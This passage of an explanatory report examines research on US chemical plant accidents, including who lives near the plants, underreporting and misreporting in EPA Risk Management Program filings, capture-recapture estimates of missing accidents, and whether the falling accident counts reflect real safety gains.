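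The researchers explain the pattern by who bears the loss. When a company has heavy debts, its creditors bear much of the cost of a disaster but have no say in how much the company spends on prevention. A company with large sales loses more revenue when an accident stops production, so it has more reason to take care. This is plausible, but so are other explanations. For example, indebted companies may own older plants. The filings do not record equipment age or maintenance spending, so researchers cannot use them to decide between these explanations.

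The sample also leaves out most small and privately owned companies, as well as the public waterworks and sewage plants that make up a large part of the register. The result is useful to an insurer or regulator who deals with large chemical companies, but it provides no information about local water departments.

### Who lives near the plants that have accidents?

Elliott, Wang and colleagues (2004), in *Environmental justice*, asked whether poor and minority communities face more danger from chemical plants. They combined accident histories from 15,083 plants with 1990 census data for the 2,333 surrounding counties, and separated two kinds of risk. *Location risk* is the risk that a community has a large plant with a lot of hazardous chemicals. *Operations risk* is the risk that the plant has an accident.

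Separating location risk from a plant's other risks matters because the remedies differ. Planners and companies can reduce location risk when they choose sites, but once a plant is built, only better operation or a smaller stock of chemicals will make it safer for the neighbours.

The researchers found that larger and more chemical-intensive plants tended to be in counties with larger African-American populations and in counties with high median incomes and high income inequality. To isolate operations risk, they then compared plants of similar size and hazard.

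Plants in counties with a median income above $40,000 had 2.3 times the accident risk of plants in the poorest counties, because they were bigger. After the adjustment, the two groups had the same risk.

Before the adjustment, plants in counties that were more than 20 percent African-American had about three times the accident risk of plants in counties that were less than 1 percent African-American. After it, they still had nearly twice the risk, with an interval of about 1.5 to 2.4. For plants in counties between 1 and 20 percent African-American, the remaining difference was small and not statistically significant.

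If this result is right, plants in heavily African-American counties were bigger, and they were also run less safely than similar plants elsewhere. The researchers called for closer monitoring and enforcement there. Differences in reporting could have produced the same pattern, but the researchers could think of no reason why plants in those counties would report more fully than others. A more serious objection is that the hazard measure is crude, so some of what looks like operations risk may be location risk that it missed. Counties are also large, so a county's average may not describe the people who live next to a plant.

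*Disproportionate Environmental Risks* (Cook, Guignet and colleagues, 2026) uses a much finer scale, the census tract, which is about the size of a neighbourhood. It covers 17,437 plants and the 2,275 accidents they reported from 2004 to 2019. Tracts more than five kilometres from any RMP plant were on average 8.9 percent Black. The Black share was 7.7 percentage points higher in tracts within five kilometres of a plant, which confirms the earlier finding about location.

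The evidence on operations is weaker. Before any accident, the Black share of the population was 2 percentage points higher near plants that later had one than near other plants, a difference that chance could explain. The White share was a statistically significant 5.6 points lower near the plants that later had accidents. But this study did not adjust for a plant's size or hazard, so even that difference could reflect where the big plants are.

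After an accident, the estimated Black share was a further 5.9 points higher, at almost 25 percent. Cook and colleagues suggest that White residents moved away while Black residents stayed or moved in. Their method cannot establish this, because it compares neighbourhoods with one another as well as with their own past. The population data begin in 2006, so a neighbourhood with an accident in 2004 counts as "after" throughout. Plants with frequent accidents are more likely to have had an early one. Some of the apparent change may therefore be a lasting difference between neighbourhoods near accident-prone plants and those near other plants, which would be closer to the 2004 finding. A study that followed the same neighbourhoods over time and adjusted for how hazardous each plant was could help settle the question.

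### Do everyday injuries predict process accidents?

BP was wrong to trust its injury rates before the Texas City explosion, but that does not show that such rates are a bad guide in general. Many safety professionals believed that a company careful enough to prevent falls and cuts would also prevent explosions.

To test the belief, Elliott and colleagues compared the RMP accident histories for 1996–2000 with the illness and injury records that companies sent to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) over the same years. The two agencies had no common identification number for plants, so the researchers matched records by name and address. The 1,086 matched plants averaged 3.4 everyday injuries and illnesses a year per 100 full-time workers.

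Plants that had had a process accident with serious consequences, such as a death, an evacuation or at least $100,000 of damage, had an everyday injury rate 24 percent lower than the others. This comparison was again confounded by how hazardous the plants were. Food processors, particularly poultry plants, have more everyday injuries than petrochemical plants but hold far smaller amounts of dangerous chemicals.

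After adjusting for the hazard measure, the researchers found no statistically significant relationship, positive or negative, between plants' everyday injury rates and their process accidents. They also found none when they looked separately at 335 food processors and 228 chemical manufacturers. Plants with more than 10 everyday injuries a year per 100 workers appeared to have more process accidents with injuries, but the pattern could easily have arisen by chance.

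The study was too small to rule out a moderate link. Only 95 of the matched plants had a process accident that injured someone, and only 53 had one with the other serious consequences. But the study does not support the idea that a low everyday injury rate means a low risk of explosion. A very high injury rate may still be a reason to look more closely at a plant.

There are good reasons to expect the two kinds of safety to diverge. Rosenthal, Kleindorfer and Elliott (2006) point out in *Predicting and Confirming the Effectiveness of Systems* that an everyday accident often needs only one safeguard to fail, such as a worker's training or a guard on a machine. A process accident usually requires several safeguards to fail, often over a long period while production continues normally. The financial rewards also differ. A company that prevents everyday injuries soon pays less in workers' compensation,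 but it can't see what it saved by preventing an explosion.

### Measuring how well a plant is managed

Most safety specialists consider the quality of a plant's management the most important factor, but none of these studies measured it directly because it cannot be determined from the RMP filings.

Process accidents are too rare for a plant's own record to show how dangerous it is. Rosenthal and colleagues calculated that the average RMP plant had about three everyday injuries a year but only one reportable process accident in 40 years. If accidents happen at random at a constant rate, a plant with that average record has an 88 percent chance of going five years without one. A plant that is twice as dangerous still has a 77 percent chance, so five years without an accident reveal very little about whether a plant is average or twice as dangerous.

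Researchers have had more success with everyday injuries. Carder and Ragan surveyed staff at a company with more than 50 sites about management's commitment to safety, workers' knowledge, supervision and employee involvement. Across 12 sites, the scores closely tracked injury rates over three years, and employees' answers were a better guide to those rates than managers'. But when other researchers tried to validate a similar survey against chemical leaks at six major-hazard sites in Europe, the accident data were too sparse and poor to give a robust answer.

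Rosenthal and colleagues proposed solving this problem by using the RMP register for a *case-control study*, a design that epidemiologists use for rare diseases. Researchers would start with 100 plants that had recently had a serious accident, rather than choosing plants at random and waiting for accidents. They would match these with 100 plants that had similar processes, chemicals and regulation but no such accident. Then they would confidentially survey employees at both groups about, for example, whether maintenance was on time, whether managers corrected the faults that audits found, and whether staff followed the procedures for changing a process. If late maintenance were much more common at the accident plants, it would be a promising warning sign.

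Choosing plants by whether they had reported an accident is efficient, because a random sample of 200 plants from the first filings would have included only about 15 with any reported accident, too few for a useful comparison. The weakness is that the survey comes after the accident, when managers may have fixed the worst faults and employees may remember the old ones more vividly. The researchers therefore suggested following the same plants for another five years and comparing the survey answers with the next accident histories. They acknowledged that 100 plants in each group might be too few to detect weaker warning signs.

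Later researchers instead studied membership of a safety programme. After Bhopal, the American chemical industry's trade association created Responsible Care, which requires members to follow codes on safety and pollution. Chief executives must sign annual reports on their companies' performance, and plants must audit themselves. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) examined 2,963 chemical plants from 1988 to 2001, using accidents reported to OSHA rather than RMP filings.

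Members had more accidents than non-members. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides on the same research, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, give annual rates of 1.59 accidents per 100 plants for members and 1.12 for non-members. But companies chose whether to join, and those with more dangerous plants may have had more reason to do so. The researchers therefore needed a factor that influenced the decision to join without directly affecting accidents, and they used the share of a company's toxic emissions made up of pollutants under strict federal limits. Companies that had to cut those pollutants anyway could meet part of the Responsible Care pledge at little extra cost, so they were more likely to join.

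With this method, they estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a 69 percent reduction. Comparing members with similar non-members gave an estimate of only 0.66, which would be a reduction of roughly 30 percent.

The larger estimate is hard to accept. According to the slides, it is significant only at the 10 percent level, a looser standard than usual. The model also implies that, without the programme, members would have had 4.3 accidents of all kinds per 100 plants a year, but 6.7 accidents involving process safety or breaches related to the programme's codes. That is impossible, because the second group is part of the first. The smaller estimate is more believable, though matching cannot remove unmeasured differences.

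Any benefit may also have faded. In 2005 the trade association began requiring members to be certified by an outside auditor. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) compared the change in accidents at member plants with the change at other plants, using a sample of 1,136 plants between 1996 and 2010. They found no statistically significant effect. In an earlier version of the research, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (2014), they also applied a model similar to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's to the years 1995–2010 and found that membership was no longer associated with significantly fewer accidents. They suggest that the programme may have helped mainly in its early years, or that other companies had since caught up.

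This is somewhat relevant to the dispute over the EPA's outside audits but doesn't settle it. Responsible Care sent auditors to every member, including many that were already well run. The 2024 amendments would send them only to plants that had just had an accident, where they are more likely to find problems.

### Where to inspect and what to change

Inspectors can visit few plants, so it helps to know which ones are risky. In 2019 the EPA inspected about 2 percent of RMP plants, according to government figures that Cook and colleagues cite. Florida, which runs its own programme, inspects about 12 percent a year. At 2 percent a year, the average plant would wait 50 years for a visit. If inspectors had chosen plants at random from the first filings, about 8 in every 100 would have had an accident in the previous five years. If they had chosen only plants with a hazard measure between 50 and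 150, about 40 in every 100 would have.

Many of the predictors, including the number of employees, the region and the parent company's debt, are useful only for choosing which plants to examine. Nobody would expect a refinery to become safer by dismissing half its staff. A plant manager can't change the region or the parent company's debt, and a safety regulator has no power over a company's borrowing, although an insurer could consider debt when setting premiums. Given the community findings, regulators could check whether plants in heavily African-American counties receive as many inspections as equally hazardous plants elsewhere.

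The quantity of chemicals is different, because a company can reduce it. The hazard curve compares different plants rather than following one plant as it cuts its stocks, so it does not show exactly how much this would help. Halving the stock of one chemical lowers the measure by only 1 point, while eliminating a chemical held at 32 times its threshold lowers it by 5. A smaller stock should still help, because less can escape. But the company may then need more frequent deliveries, and each delivery carries a risk of a leak.

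The evidence is thinnest on management practices, which should be the easiest thing for a company to change. A year after the case-control proposal, Elliott and colleagues still listed safety culture, certification and audit results as subjects for future research. They also recommended better links between the identification numbers that the EPA and OSHA use for each plant, a simple improvement that would require no new reports from companies. They had been able to match only 922 of the 3,201 RMP plants that appeared eligible for OSHA's injury survey.

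## What did the chemical reports miss or get wrong?

The findings about size, hazard and debt depend on what companies wrote in their filings. Some companies failed to register a plant, left out an accident or reported it years late. Others entered wrong facts or reported events that did not qualify. These failures have different causes and remedies, and they can distort the figures in different directions.

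### Plants that never registered

The EPA relies on companies to notice that the RMP rule applies to them. When a company doesn't notice, the agency receives nothing, not even an incomplete form it could follow up on.

*EPA Can Improve Implementation of the Risk Management Program* (2009) describes how the EPA's Office of Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, looked for such plants by comparing lists. The inspectors searched the Toxics Release Inventory, in which companies report their yearly emissions and the largest amount of each chemical they had on site. They looked in four states for sites that held a lot of chlorine, ammonia or hydrogen fluoride but had no risk plan, and did the same with emergency-planning records in Oklahoma. They found 62 sites. Regional staff could explain 14 of them, and the other 48 were still suspected of lacking a required plan. Ten sites had reported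 more than 100,000 pounds of ammonia, ten times the threshold for requiring a plan.

Most of these suspicions were probably false alarms. The EPA investigated the facilities identified from the emissions inventory and found that the rule applied to none of them, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Analysis of Toxics Release Inventory Data Identifies Few Noncompliant Facilities* (2017). A later EPA search identified 563 suspected facilities, of which the agency had confirmed four. The main difficulty is that the RMP threshold applies to the amount in a single process, while the inventory gives the total for the site. A site with four separate 6,000-pound ammonia systems holds 24,000 pounds but does not have to file, because no single system exceeds the 10,000-pound threshold.

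The low yield is reassuring only about plants that appear in the inventory. Companies report to it only if they belong to certain industries and have at least ten employees, but half the plants in the first RMP filings had ten or fewer. A small farm supplier that files nothing would be on neither list. The EPA also asks people to report plants that may have failed to file, which could help find some of these.

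Officials who issue air pollution permits could have caught some unregistered plants, since the regulations require them to check that a covered plant has filed its risk plan. The EPA Office of Inspector General interviewed permit staff in four states and found that none checked independently. In two of the states, staff thought the public had no access to the filings.

A software change was cheaper than either remedy. Since the 2016 reporting year, the program that companies use for the emissions inventory has warned whoever enters an amount above an RMP threshold as they type it. The EPA doesn't have to investigate hundreds of compliant plants.

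A warning will not help if a company knows the rule and wants to avoid it. The University of Pennsylvania team that analysed the filings visited plants in 2003 and asked managers how a plant could avoid filing, but not whether theirs had. The managers mentioned leaving chemicals in railway tank cars, which did not count towards the threshold, and disconnecting a pipe so that two tanks no longer counted as one. Neither step makes the neighbours much safer. One city-owned plant did count its tank cars, because their contents could escape too, although it might not have had to file without them.

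The register also included plants that had closed. In September 2005, 1,516 plants had missed the deadline for their five-yearly update, and the EPA had still not resolved 452 of those cases by March 2008. One regional office sent 373 letters to overdue plants, and about 130 came back undeliverable, some because the plant had closed. Closed plants make the accident rate look too low, because they add to the number of plants but cannot have accidents, though the effect was probably small. In March 2008, 664 plants were overdue, about 5 percent of the register, so even if all of them had closed, removing them would have raised the rate by about a twentieth.

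### Accidents that companies left out

Before the first filing deadline, managers told the Pennsylvania researchers that they generally understood what the rule required. In 2003, the researchers tested this by visiting sites and asking managers how they had answered particular questions. They interviewed seven groups, including a consultant who had helped more than 20 small firms. The sites were in three states and ranged from small to large plants.

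The managers had used very different reporting triggers:

- Some plants reported every accident.
- Some believed that they had to report any release above a certain quantity, whether or not it did harm.
- One company reported on-site property damage only if it exceeded $250,000.
- One employee thought that, if a plant held two listed chemicals, only accidents with the larger stock counted.

Suppose a fire causes $100,000 of damage on site and injures nobody. The first kind of plant would report it, but the company with the $250,000 limit would not. A researcher who compared their records would conclude that the first plant was more dangerous.

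The form made this confusion likely. Companies had to state whether the plant had had any "reportable accidents" in the last five years, but the definition was in separate instructions. For the 2004 filings, the EPA added a definition to the instructions for that section, but it referred to any property damage on site, while the regulation still said "significant" damage. Neither specified a dollar amount. A fixed threshold, like the CSB's $1 million, would at least have given every company the same rule.

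Seven interviews can reveal kinds of mistakes but not how common they are. The researchers stopped interviewing because they kept hearing the same themes, which is a reasonable way to discover problems but doesn't justify concluding, for example, that one in seven companies used a $250,000 limit.

Older federal databases had similar gaps. GAO's *Chemical Accident Safety* (1996), a review by Congress's auditors, repeated the EPA's own view that there was significant evidence of underreporting. Some companies did not know they had to report. Others may have left out facts that could incriminate them, and nobody independently verified the reports.

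The best direct evidence of missing reports is *Feasibility of Using Federal Incident Databases to Measure and Improve Chemical Safety* (2002), from the Mary Kay O'Connor Process Safety Center at Texas A&M University. It compared records from the National Response Center, the federal hotline, with two Department of Transportation databases, one on hazardous cargo and one on pipelines, and concluded that a significant number of incidents in the transport databases had never reached the hotline. Confusion about overlapping reporting duties is a more likely explanation for most of these gaps than concealment, because another part of the government already had a record of the incidents.

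The Mary Kay O'Connor Process Safety Center did not say what share of incidents was missing. In its summary report, *2001 Assessment of Chemical Safety in the United States* (2002), it acknowledged that it was difficult to know how many incidents went unreported and how many appeared more than once.

### Reports that arrived late

An accident reported late is missing from every count until the report reaches the database. Since 2004, companies have had six months to add an accident to their RMP filing. Axios' *Some chemical accidents are reported too late* describes an analysis by the United Auto Workers union of how well companies met that deadline. In early 2015, the EPA's data showed 123 accidents for 2013. By 2021, it showed 164 for that year.

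The last deadline for reporting a 2013 accident passed in mid-2014. If the additions were late reports rather than corrections, reports for a quarter of the accidents eventually recorded for that year were at least six months overdue when the union first looked. Critics told Axios that some companies wait until their next five-year update to report accidents, which would explain why an accident can take years to appear. In its own comparison, Axios found that the number of accidents recorded for 2017 to 2021 rose from 566 to 636 in five months.

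Late reports make recent years look safer than they were. An analyst can partly correct for this by comparing counts taken the same length of time after each year ended. The 2013 count was 75 percent complete in early 2015. If another year shows 90 accidents after the same interval, a reasonable first guess for the final total is 90 ÷ 0.75, or 120. The guess will be wrong if companies have become faster or slower at reporting, so the agency should keep its old data releases to check whether reporting speed has changed. European counts need the same caution for longer because of the governments' delays of three years or more.

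### Wrong entries

The first RMP filings listed the deaths of 32 employees and 56 other people, but all 56 non-employee deaths were errors. The filings had classed 45 of them as firefighters and other public responders, and 11 as other people who were on site but did not work there. The errors were discovered after the Pennsylvania researchers, surprised that so many outsiders could have died without publicity, asked the EPA to check. No more than six plants had made the errors, so a few phone calls would have been enough to correct the national total.

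The researchers believed that an ambiguous question had caused most of these errors, and the EPA rewrote it. But in the second wave of filings, reports of two accidents included another 25 responder deaths that had not happened. Rare and serious entries should therefore be checked with the person who made them, even after the wording of a question has been improved.

Other mistakes were less dramatic but more common. About 11 percent of plants gave a longitude outside the United States, often because they left out the minus sign, which put them in Asia. The question about employees used the abbreviation "FTE", which some people read as full-time employees and others as full-time equivalents. Some managers left out office and research staff. The official definition excluded contractors, although some plants had hundreds on site every day. One person who had apparently not read the instructions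 told the researchers, "I didn't think it was that important."

The reported quantities of chemicals were also uncertain. Staff at one plant called the treatment of tank cars the "single biggest problem in interpretation". Staff at another thought they had to report an entire flammable mixture as propane if propane made up more than 1 percent of it. A third plant reported its normal maximum stock in one part of its filing and the full capacity of its tanks in another.

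Unusual figures can be correct. In the first filings, 888 plants reported no employees and 14 reported more than 15,000. The EPA found that the 14 were military bases. Many of the plants with no employees were storage sites or water facilities, and some storage sites had staff for only part of the year. Deleting the extreme values would have removed real plants from the data.

Errors in emergency calls can be hard to correct. Managers told the Pennsylvania team that they had less than 15 minutes to report some releases, so they called even when they were unsure how much had escaped. If they later found that the release had been too small to report, they struggled to get the entry removed. GAO noted that companies did not have to update their first reports to the EPA's emergency notification database.

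A change in definition can distort the data more than many individual mistakes. That database recorded 1,147 deaths in 1987 and 201 in 1989, but the 1987 and 1988 figures included animals. A reader who didn't know this might have credited the drop to a new safety measure.

### Events that did not qualify

In the first wave of RMP filings, 441 of the 1,896 reported accidents (23.3 percent) had no reportable consequence, such as an injury, an evacuation or property damage. The share was the same in the second wave (283 of 1,214), so the clearer definition in the 2004 instructions had no visible effect.

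Some companies reported accidents they didn't have to because they had misunderstood what triggered a report. Others may have reported an accident before they knew its consequences and never removed the entry. The problem was worst among the plants that listed the most accidents. Ten plants in the first wave reported at least ten accidents each, 131 in all, and EPA staff judged that 116 of those were probably not reportable.

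This affects the earlier finding that 338 plants had more than half of the accidents. If the total still included those 116 reports, removing them would lower the share from 56 to about 53 percent. Accidents would still be concentrated at a few plants, but some of the plants that looked most dangerous were probably just the most willing to report.

Records of calls to the federal hotline needed more cleaning. The Mary Kay O'Connor Process Safety Center started with 28,573 incident records for 1998 and removed 4,217 because they were not chemical incidents by its definition. It also looked for duplicates created when several people reported the same event. These are hard to recognise if one caller gives a trade name and another the chemical name, or if the callers disagree about the time. The centre deleted fewer than 250 duplicates, less than 1 percent of the records, whereas GAO cited an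 estimate of 5 percent for the related EPA database. The difference may be partly because the centre kept both records whenever it was unsure.

Extra reports are usually a smaller problem than missing ones, because an analyst can remove an event that didn't need to be reported but cannot study one that was never reported. The CSB chose to risk extra reports when it told companies to report if in doubt. This works only if the reports contain enough information to sort the events later. The RMP form did, because it asked about each kind of harm separately. The extra reports may also include useful near misses, but they cannot be used to calculate a near-miss rate, because most companies correctly left such events out.

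### Which findings survive the errors?

The effect of an error depends on whether it is related to the characteristics that researchers are comparing, such as a plant's size, location or owner. Misreporting is *random* if all plants are equally likely to make the error, and *systematic* if some kinds of plant make it more often than others.

The following invented example compares 1,000 large plants with 1,000 small ones.

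| | Large plants with a recorded accident | Small plants with a recorded accident | Apparent ratio of risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 200 | 50 | 4 |
| Half of all accident plants fail to report, regardless of size | 100 | 25 | 4 |
| All accident plants report, but so do 2% of plants without an accident | 216 | 69 | 3.1 |
| 90% of large accident plants report, but only 40% of small ones | 180 | 20 | 9 |

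In the second row, the accident rates are half their true values, but the comparison between large and small plants is still right. In the third, the rates are too high and the difference between the plants looks smaller than it is. The last row shows systematic misreporting, which more than doubles the apparent effect of size. This kind of misreporting could also make two equally dangerous groups look different.

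The Pennsylvania researchers used this distinction to defend their work. They accepted that the filings might miscount accidents and suspected that the true number was higher. But they still trusted the associations they found between accidents and plant features. Random errors usually weaken such associations, so better data would probably have shown stronger ones. Systematic errors could have produced false associations, but the researchers could think of no plausible reason why, for example, companies with high sales would report fewer of their accidents.

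The study's interviews suggest a possible reason. A loss of $250,000 is minor for a company with billions in sales but could ruin a small one. If large companies tended to set higher limits for "significant" damage, they would report fewer accidents even if they had just as many. The estimated effect of sales on accidents was small, so a modest difference in reporting could account for it. The result for injuries is more reliable because companies had to report injuries regardless of the cost of the damage.

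The finding about plant size is more reliable. Some small plants were unfamiliar with the rule and may have left out more of their accidents than large plants with specialist staff did. But plants with about 1,000 employees had roughly ten times the risk of plants with fewer than ten. For underreporting alone to explain that gap, the small plants would have had to leave out about nine-tenths of their accidents, even if the large plants reported all of theirs. Underreporting may have widened the gap, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

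The hazard result is also fairly reliable. Confusion about tank cars made the recorded quantities less accurate, but a plant that reported twice its true stock of one chemical would score only one point too high on the hazard measure.

### Estimating what is missing

*Capture-recapture* is a method for estimating how many events a database is missing. Biologists developed it to count animals. To count fish, they catch and mark some, release them, and later catch a second batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch indicates what share of the whole population they marked.

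For accidents, two lists take the place of the two catches. If *n*₁ is the number of accidents on the first list, *n*₂ the number on the second and *m* the number on both, the estimated total is:

N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 150 accidents appear in a regulator's database, 80 appear in hospital records, and 60 appear in both. The database includes 60 of the 80 hospital cases, or 75 percent. If it includes the same share of all accidents, the total is 150 ÷ 0.75, or 200. The two lists together contain 170 different accidents (150 + 80 − 60), so about 30 are on neither.

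The calculation requires both lists to cover the same kind of event, over the same period and in the same places. The matching between them must also be accurate. If misspelt names hid 12 of the 60 matches, the estimate would wrongly rise from 200 accidents to 250.

The hardest requirement to meet is that the lists be *independent*, meaning that an accident's presence on one does not change its chance of being on the other. Serious accidents usually break this rule, because an explosion that kills three people will probably reach both the regulator and the newspapers, while a small leak may reach neither.

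Another invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose there are 100 serious accidents and 100 minor ones, and each list includes 90 percent of the serious accidents and 20 percent of the minor ones, for a total of 110. If the lists are independent within each group, they share 81 serious accidents and 4 minor ones, or 85 in all. The formula gives 110 × 110 ÷ 85, or about 142, when the true total is 200. Both lists miss many of the same minor accidents, so they overlap heavily and look more complete than they are.

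In this example, estimating each group separately fixes the error. The formula gives 90 × 90 ÷ 81 = 100 serious accidents and 20 × 20 ÷ 4 = 100 minor ones, which add up to the correct total. Analysts can separate accidents by severity, industry and plant size, but they may not know every reason two lists overlap.

Dependence can also make the estimate too high. If companies that report to one agency assume they don't need to tell another, too few accidents will appear on both lists. Copying makes the estimate too low. A database built partly from hotline calls will match the hotline's records even if both have missed many accidents.

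The CSB's comparison with the hotline shows the practical difficulty. It supplies *n*₁ (the board's 1,923 releases) and *m* (the 253 matches), but *n*₂ would have to count only the hotline records that met the CSB's criteria for death or injury, not all the tens of thousands of calls.

A regulator could get a more trustworthy second list by choosing plants at random and having inspectors search their maintenance, medical and insurance records for reportable accidents. Random selection would avoid inspecting only plants that were good at paperwork. If the inspectors found 40 accidents and the database already had 30 of them, the regulator could estimate that it was receiving about three-quarters of the reports it should. But a company that hid an accident from the regulator might also have kept it out of its own records, so even this method would probably undercount the missing accidents.

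## Do fewer reports mean fewer accidents?

An incomplete database can still show a trend if companies leave out the same share of accidents each year. Suppose 200 accidents happen every year. If companies report 75 percent of them at first and 60 percent later, the count drops from 150 to 120, although nothing has become safer. The RMP filings showed a drop of about that size between the first wave and the second.

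### Following the same plants

In the first wave, 15,145 plants reported 1,896 accidents over five years. In the second, 12,065 plants reported 1,214. Reported accidents per 100 plants fell about 20 percent, from 12.5 to 10.1.

But some plants filed in only one wave. If the most accident-prone plants had closed or failed to file again, the rate would have dropped without any plant becoming safer. Kleindorfer and colleagues therefore followed a *cohort*, a fixed group of 10,446 plants that filed in both waves and were still on the register at the end of 2005. Reported accidents at these plants fell by 21.5 percent, far more than chance could explain.

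The plants that left the register were safer than those in the cohort, so the worry about accident-prone plants was misplaced. Subtracting the cohort from the totals shows that the plants outside it, most of which left the register, had about 9 accidents per 100 plants in the first wave, compared with 14 in the cohort. The departures raised the average rate, but the newcomers in the second wave had very few accidents, which lowered it by roughly the same amount.

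| Accidents at the cohort plants | First wave | Second wave | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reported accidents | 1,477 | 1,160 | −21% |
| Any worker injury | 761 | 540 | −29% |
| Worker injury and no other consequence | 569 | 392 | −31% |
| Any on-site property damage | 311 | 279 | −10% |
| On-site property damage and no other consequence | 128 | 119 | −7% |
| Any off-site consequence | 325 | 305 | −6% |

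Most of the fall came from accidents that injured workers. Accidents that affected the neighbours showed no statistically significant change, and neither did the average number of people hurt per plant.

The plants also held more chemicals in the second wave. Their average score on the hazard measure rose from 6.12 to 6.50, the same increase as if each plant held about 15 percent more of every listed chemical. More hazardous plants had more accidents in the first wave, so a rise in accidents would have been less surprising than a fall.

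Kleindorfer and colleagues add that the chemical industry was producing more, which would make the fall in accidents per tonne even larger. Their figures show output about 10 percent higher in 2000–2004 than in 1996–1999, but much of that growth came from medicines. Output of basic chemicals, which is probably a better guide to the plants on the register, hardly changed.

### Why did the reports fall?

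The drop in yearly accident counts could mean that plants became safer or that companies changed how they reported accidents, and its timing fits both explanations. The counts began to drop in 1999, and the RMP rule took effect in June of that year. Two-thirds of the cohort also made their first filing that month, so any later accident went into their second. If companies had only filled in the second form differently, the drop would have begun at the same time.

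Better maintenance and equipment should also have reduced the number of releases that reached the neighbours, but those accidents fell by only 20. Random variation could easily shift the difference between two counts of this size by about 50 in either direction, so the true fall could have been as large as a fifth, or there could have been none.

The count may also have fallen because fewer people worked near the hazards. Some companies moved operators into protected control rooms, and farming businesses automated some of their work. If a pipe bursts in an empty building and does little damage, the company has nothing to report. Moving workers away would therefore protect them and lower the count, even if pipes burst just as often and neighbours faced the same danger as before.

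The property damage figures fit this explanation well. Plants had nearly as many damaging accidents as before, but fewer of them injured workers. Accidents that damaged the plant and also injured a worker fell from 132 to 88, while those that damaged it without injuring a worker rose slightly, from 179 to 191.

Companies may also have become more selective about what they reported. Kleindorfer and colleagues consider this a reasonable explanation for at least some of the fall. The cohort reported 245 fewer accidents with consequences in the second wave, and accidents that caused only worker injuries, on-site damage or both made up 230 of that difference. Managers have more discretion over reporting these accidents than over reporting an evacuation that the public already knows about.

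Changes in record-keeping can greatly alter national injury statistics. Kleindorfer and colleagues cite Friedman and Forst, who attributed 83 percent of a 2.4 million drop in recorded workplace injuries and illnesses to changes in OSHA's record-keeping rules. Stricter enforcement can raise the number of recorded injuries. After OSHA began to police injury records more strictly in 1985 and imposed record-high fines, the recorded injury rate among makers of organic chemicals rose by almost half within three years.

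Some evidence counts against a change in reporting, though. The researchers' interviews showed that companies set very different limits for "significant" damage, so a manager who wanted to report less could most easily have left out accidents that only damaged property. Reports of those accidents fell by just 7 percent. The researchers also read the descriptions of 85 accidents that companies had reported as having no consequences. They judged 58 of these reports probably correct, 3 wrong and 24 unclear, and found no systematic bias.

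A combination of fewer exposed workers and less reporting of minor injuries therefore explains the figures better than a general fall in releases does. We can't tell from the filings how much each contributed, because they don't record how many people worked near each process or which injuries a company decided not to report.

### Did the rule do what the EPA forecast?

In 1996 the EPA had to estimate how many accidents its RMP rule would prevent. OSHA had predicted that its Process Safety Management standard would cut accidents by 80 percent. The EPA considered this optimistic and reduced it to 50 percent. It then assumed that the RMP rule would double companies' spending on prevention, and that this would halve the remaining damage. Under these assumptions, out of every 100 accidents, the OSHA standard would prevent 50 and the RMP rule another 25. The EPA had little data to support either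 step.

The fall of 21.5 percent is well short of the 75 percent of accidents that the OSHA standard and the EPA's RMP rule were together supposed to prevent. It is close to the 25 percent that the EPA credited to its own rule, but both rules were in force by the second wave. The fall may understate their effect, because nobody has a baseline count that neither rule had influenced. The OSHA standard dates from 1992, so part of its effect may have come before the accident histories began. Some companies may also have started to prepare for the RMP rule when the EPA published it in 1996, which would have lowered the first-wave count.

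European records don't show a large fall either. According to Wood and Fabbri, major accidents in the eMARS database have stayed at around 30 a year since 1994. Membership changed here too, and without the 13 countries that joined the EU from 2004 onwards, the average drops from 31 to 27. A steady count while industry grows may mean fewer accidents per tonne produced, but people who live near the plants are in no less danger.

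The EPA also predicted that the rule would produce $174 million in benefits and $97 million in costs a year, assuming about 66,000 plants would file. Scaled to the 12,065 plants in the second wave and converted to 2007 dollars, those figures become $42 million in benefits and $23 million in costs. Kleindorfer and colleagues calculated the dollar value of the actual changes in deaths, on-site injuries and on-site damage between the waves, and found a benefit of minus $2.7 million a year.

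That result is weak evidence against the rule. It rests on the assumption that the rule caused every change between the waves, and it cannot include accidents the rule may have prevented in either period. It also depends heavily on a single explosion.

### How one accident can reverse a trend

The calculation valued each death at $5.4 million, and deaths rose by 15 between the waves. The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005 killed 15 workers. Without those deaths, the annual benefit would have been about $18.7 million instead of minus $2.7 million.

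Worker deaths across the whole register rose from 32 in the first wave to 44 in the second. Without the Texas City accident, they would have fallen to 29.

Another accident distorts the medical figures in the opposite direction. In October 1995, poisonous vapour escaped from a railway tank car at the Gaylord Chemical plant in Bogalusa, Louisiana. In the first wave, companies reported that 6,057 people outside their plants had received medical treatment short of a hospital stay, and Bogalusa accounted for 4,624 of them. The second-wave total was 898, a fall of 85 percent, or 37 percent if Bogalusa is left out. A reader would therefore conclude that chemical accidents had become more harmful or far less harmful, depending on whether they looked only at deaths or only at medical treatments.

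Kleindorfer and colleagues object to removing such accidents as outliers, because rare disasters are a real part of the risk and preventing them is a large part of the rule's purpose. The result also depends on how many accidents the analyst removes. Worker injuries per plant in the cohort fell by 18 percent with every accident included, by 25 percent without the worst accident in each wave, and by 32 percent without the worst two. It is better to publish the number of accidents beside the number of people harmed, and to name any accident that makes up a large share of the total.

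### Why are reports to the CSB rising?

The EPA's count kept falling, to 81 accidents in 2023, and late reports are unlikely to be the reason. Even if a quarter of that year's reports were still missing, the final total would be 108, well below the 147 recorded in 2014.

Reports to the CSB, by contrast, have risen. *Reported Chemical Accidents Rise 60% Since 2021* (2026), from the coatings trade magazine PCI, takes its figures from the board's spreadsheet. Companies reported 83 accidents for 2021 and 133 for 2025. Accidents that caused a death or serious injury rose from 60 to 91, and the rest, which must have qualified through property damage alone, rose from 23 to 42. Inflation probably added a few of the latter, because the damage threshold for reporting stays at $1 million while repairs become more expensive.

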